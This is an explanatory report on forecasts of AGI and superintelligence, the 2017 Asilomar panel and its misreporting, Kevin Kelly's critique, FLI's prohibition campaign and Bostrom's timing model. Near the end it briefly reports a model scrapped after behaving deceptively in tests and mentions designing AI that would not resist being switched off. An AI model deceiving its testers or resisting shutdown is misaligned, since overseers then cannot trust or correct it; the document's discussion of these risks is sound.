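The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median forecast of 2050 from a panel of experts in 2026. The forecast is for AI that can handle at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical jobs, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This excludes plumbing and surgery, which the 2023 survey's "every task" includes. Superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, gave a median of 2047.

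Both years are conditional, which is easy to miss when they are quoted alone. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100, and 2050 was the median date if that happened. The overall chance by 2050 was therefore half of 80%, or 40%. The experts also put 75% of the conditional chance before 2065, or 60% overall, so the year with an even chance is somewhere between the two, perhaps around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate questions, but it shows that the panel was less confident about 2050 than the year alone suggests.

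The closest modern counterpart to the Asilomar poll took place in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on AI safety and other threats to human survival. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 2033 and a mean of 2034 for a 50% chance of AGI. The mean is only a year later than the median, so there can't have been many very late answers. Nobody can work out whether the same was true at Asilomar.

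The summit poll has the same weakness as FLI's, perhaps to a greater degree. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of views, and had told them to read memos by prominent people who held those views. If so, any account of what leaders in AI safety think that relies on this poll would reflect the choice of guests as much as opinion in the field.

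But other groups also expect AGI early. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, nearly 2,000 forecasts on the website Metaculus together gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, also in February 2026. The median had once been 50 years away. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, but those who choose to forecast AGI are not a random sample either, and the website uses its own four-part definition. Even so, the agreement makes it harder to dismiss the 2033 estimate as a result of who was invited to one event.

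None of these dates has arrived yet, but some from an older poll have. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when a computing system would show adult human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts, nearly a third expected it by 1992 and about another third by 2022. The first group's prediction was too early, and by most definitions so was the second's.

Some more recent forecasts were too late. The researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 expected AI to be writing high-school essays by 2026, but students were handing in essays written by ChatGPT in early 2023. Forecast dates for human-level AI have also moved earlier, both between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and on Metaculus.

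If that continues, people will come to think of 2047 and 2050 as too late. But forecasters who give up their old date may be wrong about the new one too. Writing essays is also a single task, and a model can do it very well while still failing at other tasks that Tegmark's "any cognitive task" includes.

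## How the panel and the poll were reported and disputed

Scott Alexander published his impressions on Slate Star Codex the month after the conference, which he called partly "a coming-out party" for people who worked on AI safety. In one popular talk, the speaker urged researchers to stop treating the field as taboo. The speaker mentioned a postdoc who had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else.

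Alexander thought the programme helped to end such secrecy. Most of it covered topics such as autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and unemployment, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Sceptical researchers could therefore tell their friends they had come for the other sessions. They then heard prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and the audience applaud. He wrote that this created common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

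Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If a hundred researchers each think safety research is worthwhile but expect the others to laugh, public applause can make them all willing to say so. Applause can also persuade doubters, wrongly, that they are alone. Alexander was describing agreement about research, not about whether superintelligence is coming, but nine people answering in turn on a stage could affect an audience the same way.

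His impression was that most of the economists there believed technology was already causing unemployment, but a friend reminded him that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample. He looked up a standing panel of economists and found them uncertain but leaning the same way. A similar comparison supports the attendee poll less well, because mainstream AI researchers surveyed around that time gave later dates than the attendees did.

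Chalmers was less impressed by the panel he sat on. On his website, in *conversations, debates, and panels*, he calls it "very male and very crowded" and says that, despite the cast, "it didn't really work". He doesn't explain why, but the nine speakers shared a little over fifty minutes with questions from Tegmark and the audience. Each speaker had at most about six minutes on average, which is enough to state a position but not to defend it against eight other people.

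### How "days to years" became a forecast

Big Think reported that most of the panel expected superintelligence and that "It is just a matter of when", adding that "The predictions ranged from days to years". The panellists were estimating the takeoff time, which starts only when human-level AI exists, but a reader would conclude that somebody on stage expected superintelligence within days of January 2017. Big Think went on to quote Musk's remark about a threshold that AI must reach first, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

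In 2019 the Trustless Computing Association based an argument on the same mistake. It claimed that all the panellists thought superintelligence might come within a decade, and concluded that they "therefore mostly agreed" on an urgent need for international governance. It quoted Kurzweil, Bostrom, Hassabis and Musk, but none of the quotations includes an arrival date. Bostrom and Hassabis were worried about developers racing each other, which would be a problem whenever the race ended, so the association could have made its case for governance without the date.

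The word "all" is also almost certainly wrong. In his debate with Dennett that same year, Chalmers said he did not expect superintelligence within fifty years. If he had thought at Asilomar that it was a decade away, he would have had to change his mind a great deal in two years.

### Kevin Kelly's objection

The main published criticism came from Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, which *Wired* published on 25 April, Kelly (2017) wrote that all nine "gurus" on a panel had agreed that superhuman AI was "inevitable and not far away". The Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, described the essay as widely shared.

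Kelly linked to the panel without naming it. In the copy of *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) on his blog, The Technium, the link opens a video about 52 minutes in, where Big Think places Musk's remark about "meat sticks" in the Asilomar recording. So Kelly meant this panel, but he overstated what it had agreed. Bostrom said "probably" and Harris added a proviso about catastrophes, so neither went as far as "inevitable", and Tegmark did not ask in his quick questions how far away superintelligence was.

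Kelly's arguments don't depend on that sentence, though. The Technium lists five assumptions that he thought had no evidence behind them, and five claims that he thought had more:

| Assumption Kelly attacked | What he believed instead |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will become general-purpose, like human intelligence | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
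| People can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can imitate human thought |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| Superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly's case is most persuasive where he combines the idea that intelligence has many dimensions with the engineer's idea of a trade-off. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than us at most other things. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will do worse than specialised machines at each task. Kelly compared this with physical strength and skill. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun us, outlift us and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person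 at everything physical. If thinking works the same way, there will be many superhuman tools but nothing that fits Tegmark's definition of superintelligence.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that Kelly could be right on all five counts and superintelligence could still exist, because it doesn't have to be human-like or limitless and "only needs to outperform us". The post compared intelligence to playing centre field in baseball, which also takes several skills, such as running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the blogger at all of them, so "better" has a clear meaning even when there are many dimensions. A commenter objected that we know which skills make a good centre fielder and can measure them, which is less true of intelligence. That is a fair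 point about measuring intelligence in general, but Tegmark's definition of human-level AI requires only that a machine can do each task as well as a person.

Trade-offs, which the blogger didn't address, are a weaker obstacle than Kelly suggested. They apply when resources are fixed. A specialised system may well beat a general one of the same size, but a general system in a data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain. It can also hand tasks to specialised programs. The comparison with physical machines is less convincing now that a single language model can translate, write software and do mathematics.

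Kelly's argument against a fast takeoff was stronger. He asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, and Kurzweil replied that AI gains levels of ability at a steady rate because each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. If each level needs ten times as much computation as the last, and available computation grows tenfold every five years, AI gains one level every five years. Kelly saw this as almost the opposite of an explosion. But steady progress can still take AI past the human level, and Kurzweil said his own date of 2029 still looked comfortable. Progress would also speed up if AI began to make computation or algorithms improve faster.

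Kelly also argued against sudden change on the grounds that progress requires experiments. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argued that no one could learn how cells age just by reading everything written about them, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Hassabis said something similar about the natural sciences at Davos in 2026. The need for experiments is a good reason to doubt that a new superintelligence would cure cancer within days. It matters less for AI research, where many experiments are computer programs and more computers let people run more of them at once.

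At the end of the essay, Kelly conceded that he could be wrong, said the chance of some kind of AI singularity was above zero, and agreed that people should engineer friendly AI. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which justifies some preparation but shouldn't decide climate policy or city planning. The comparison only works if the danger from AI is also small. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, but Kelly gave no figure for AI.

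Some leading researchers still reject the subject. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the French newspaper *Libération*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said that discussing it was fine as science fiction but very harmful once it became the dominant way of talking about AI.

### Tegmark's argument from the polls

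The poll attracted far less criticism than the panel, and few papers or reviews seem to cite it. Its most important use is in *Life 3.0*, where Tegmark argues that we don't know when human-level AI will arrive, because leading experts disagree. He says it might take decades or centuries, or never happen, and that safety research should start now because it might also take decades.

Tegmark's argument depends on disagreement among the attendees, which the median doesn't show. The median could have been 2047 if everyone had answered 2047, or if the answers had ranged from 2030 to 2150 or later. Tegmark needed the spread of the answers, which FLI didn't publish for Asilomar.

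Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that nobody knows, because one of them might be right for good reasons. Tegmark's point depends on outsiders being unable to tell which one. That was reasonable to believe in 2017, when changing the wording of a survey question could move the answer by decades.

The most useful number for Tegmark's practical conclusion is the chance that human-level AI arrives before the safety work is finished. If the work takes thirty years, even a 10% chance of human-level AI within that time could justify starting immediately. The researchers Grace and her colleagues surveyed in 2016 gave a 10% chance within nine years, which supports Tegmark better than any median estimate does. But a sceptic who thinks early safety research will be useless can accept these numbers and still prefer to wait.

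### From a public survey to a call for prohibition

FLI soon began surveying the wider public. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), released in August to accompany the book, reports the answers of the first 14,866 respondents. They said when, if ever, they thought AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks, whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it and whether an AI helper should be conscious. Unlike the conference polls, this one came with a published number of respondents. But anyone could take it, and people who fill in a survey about a book on AI are not typical of the public, so the large number of responses does not make the results representative.

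The Asilomar principles allowed superintelligence as long as it served all humanity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took a much more restrictive position on 22 October 2025 in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. A later count found 71,390 signatures. FLI said it aimed to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, an effect Alexander had noticed in 2017.

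Some reporters again confused AGI with superintelligence. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to suspend the development of AGI, but the statement would allow human-level AI and prohibit only systems that significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

FLI released a poll of American adults at the same time. According to Fortune (2025), 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark summed this up as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is much better evidence for his view, because he seems to have got the 95% by subtracting 5 from 100, which would count everyone who had no opinion as an opponent of the race.

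Tegmark repeated the 95% figure in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, published in Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball objected that a legal definition of superintelligence would probably also cover useful systems, such as one that solved the open problems of mathematics without threatening anyone. He also doubted that researchers could tell whether superintelligence was safe without building large parts of it, and feared that whoever received permission to do so would have a monopoly. Tegmark replied that the law needn't define superintelligence and could instead require companies to show independent experts that a powerful system was safe before selling it, as drug companies do.

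FLI has continued campaigning since. When world leaders at the UN called for restraint in September 2026, Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted "practical solutions" (*Statement*, 2026).

### Where the panellists went next

Of the nine, only Russell is among the prominent signatories in FLI's announcement of the 2025 statement, though others may be in the full list. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Tegmark said that experts "want to ban it". Tallinn co-founded FLI, which issued the statement.

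Several of the nine had signed earlier, milder documents. Musk and Russell signed FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Hassabis and Russell among the 2023 signatories of a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Selman is on the center's full list. Signing that statement does not rule out wanting to build superintelligence, as Hassabis's job suggests he does.

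Russell seems to have become more pessimistic since Asilomar. According to Alexander, technical researchers at the conference thought they could probably build AI that was uncertain about what people want and so wouldn't resist being switched off. Russell was a leading advocate of this approach. In autumn 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, he told a reporter "I think it's about time". The Information's headline was *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

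Bostrom appears to have moved the other way. In 2017 he said it would be great if superintelligence came slowly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die without it. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If launching it immediately carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, people gain life expectancy whenever

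(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At a 97% risk almost certainly everyone dies at once, but the average is still 42 years because the few good outcomes are so long. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

The simple model also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting can be worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. In many of the cases he considers, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, a pause similar to the one he hoped for at Asilomar.

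Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, called Bostrom's paper "a bit of a shock" from someone known as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist in the paper, and leaves future generations for later work. He also cites his own 2003 finding that if future people are given full weight, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.
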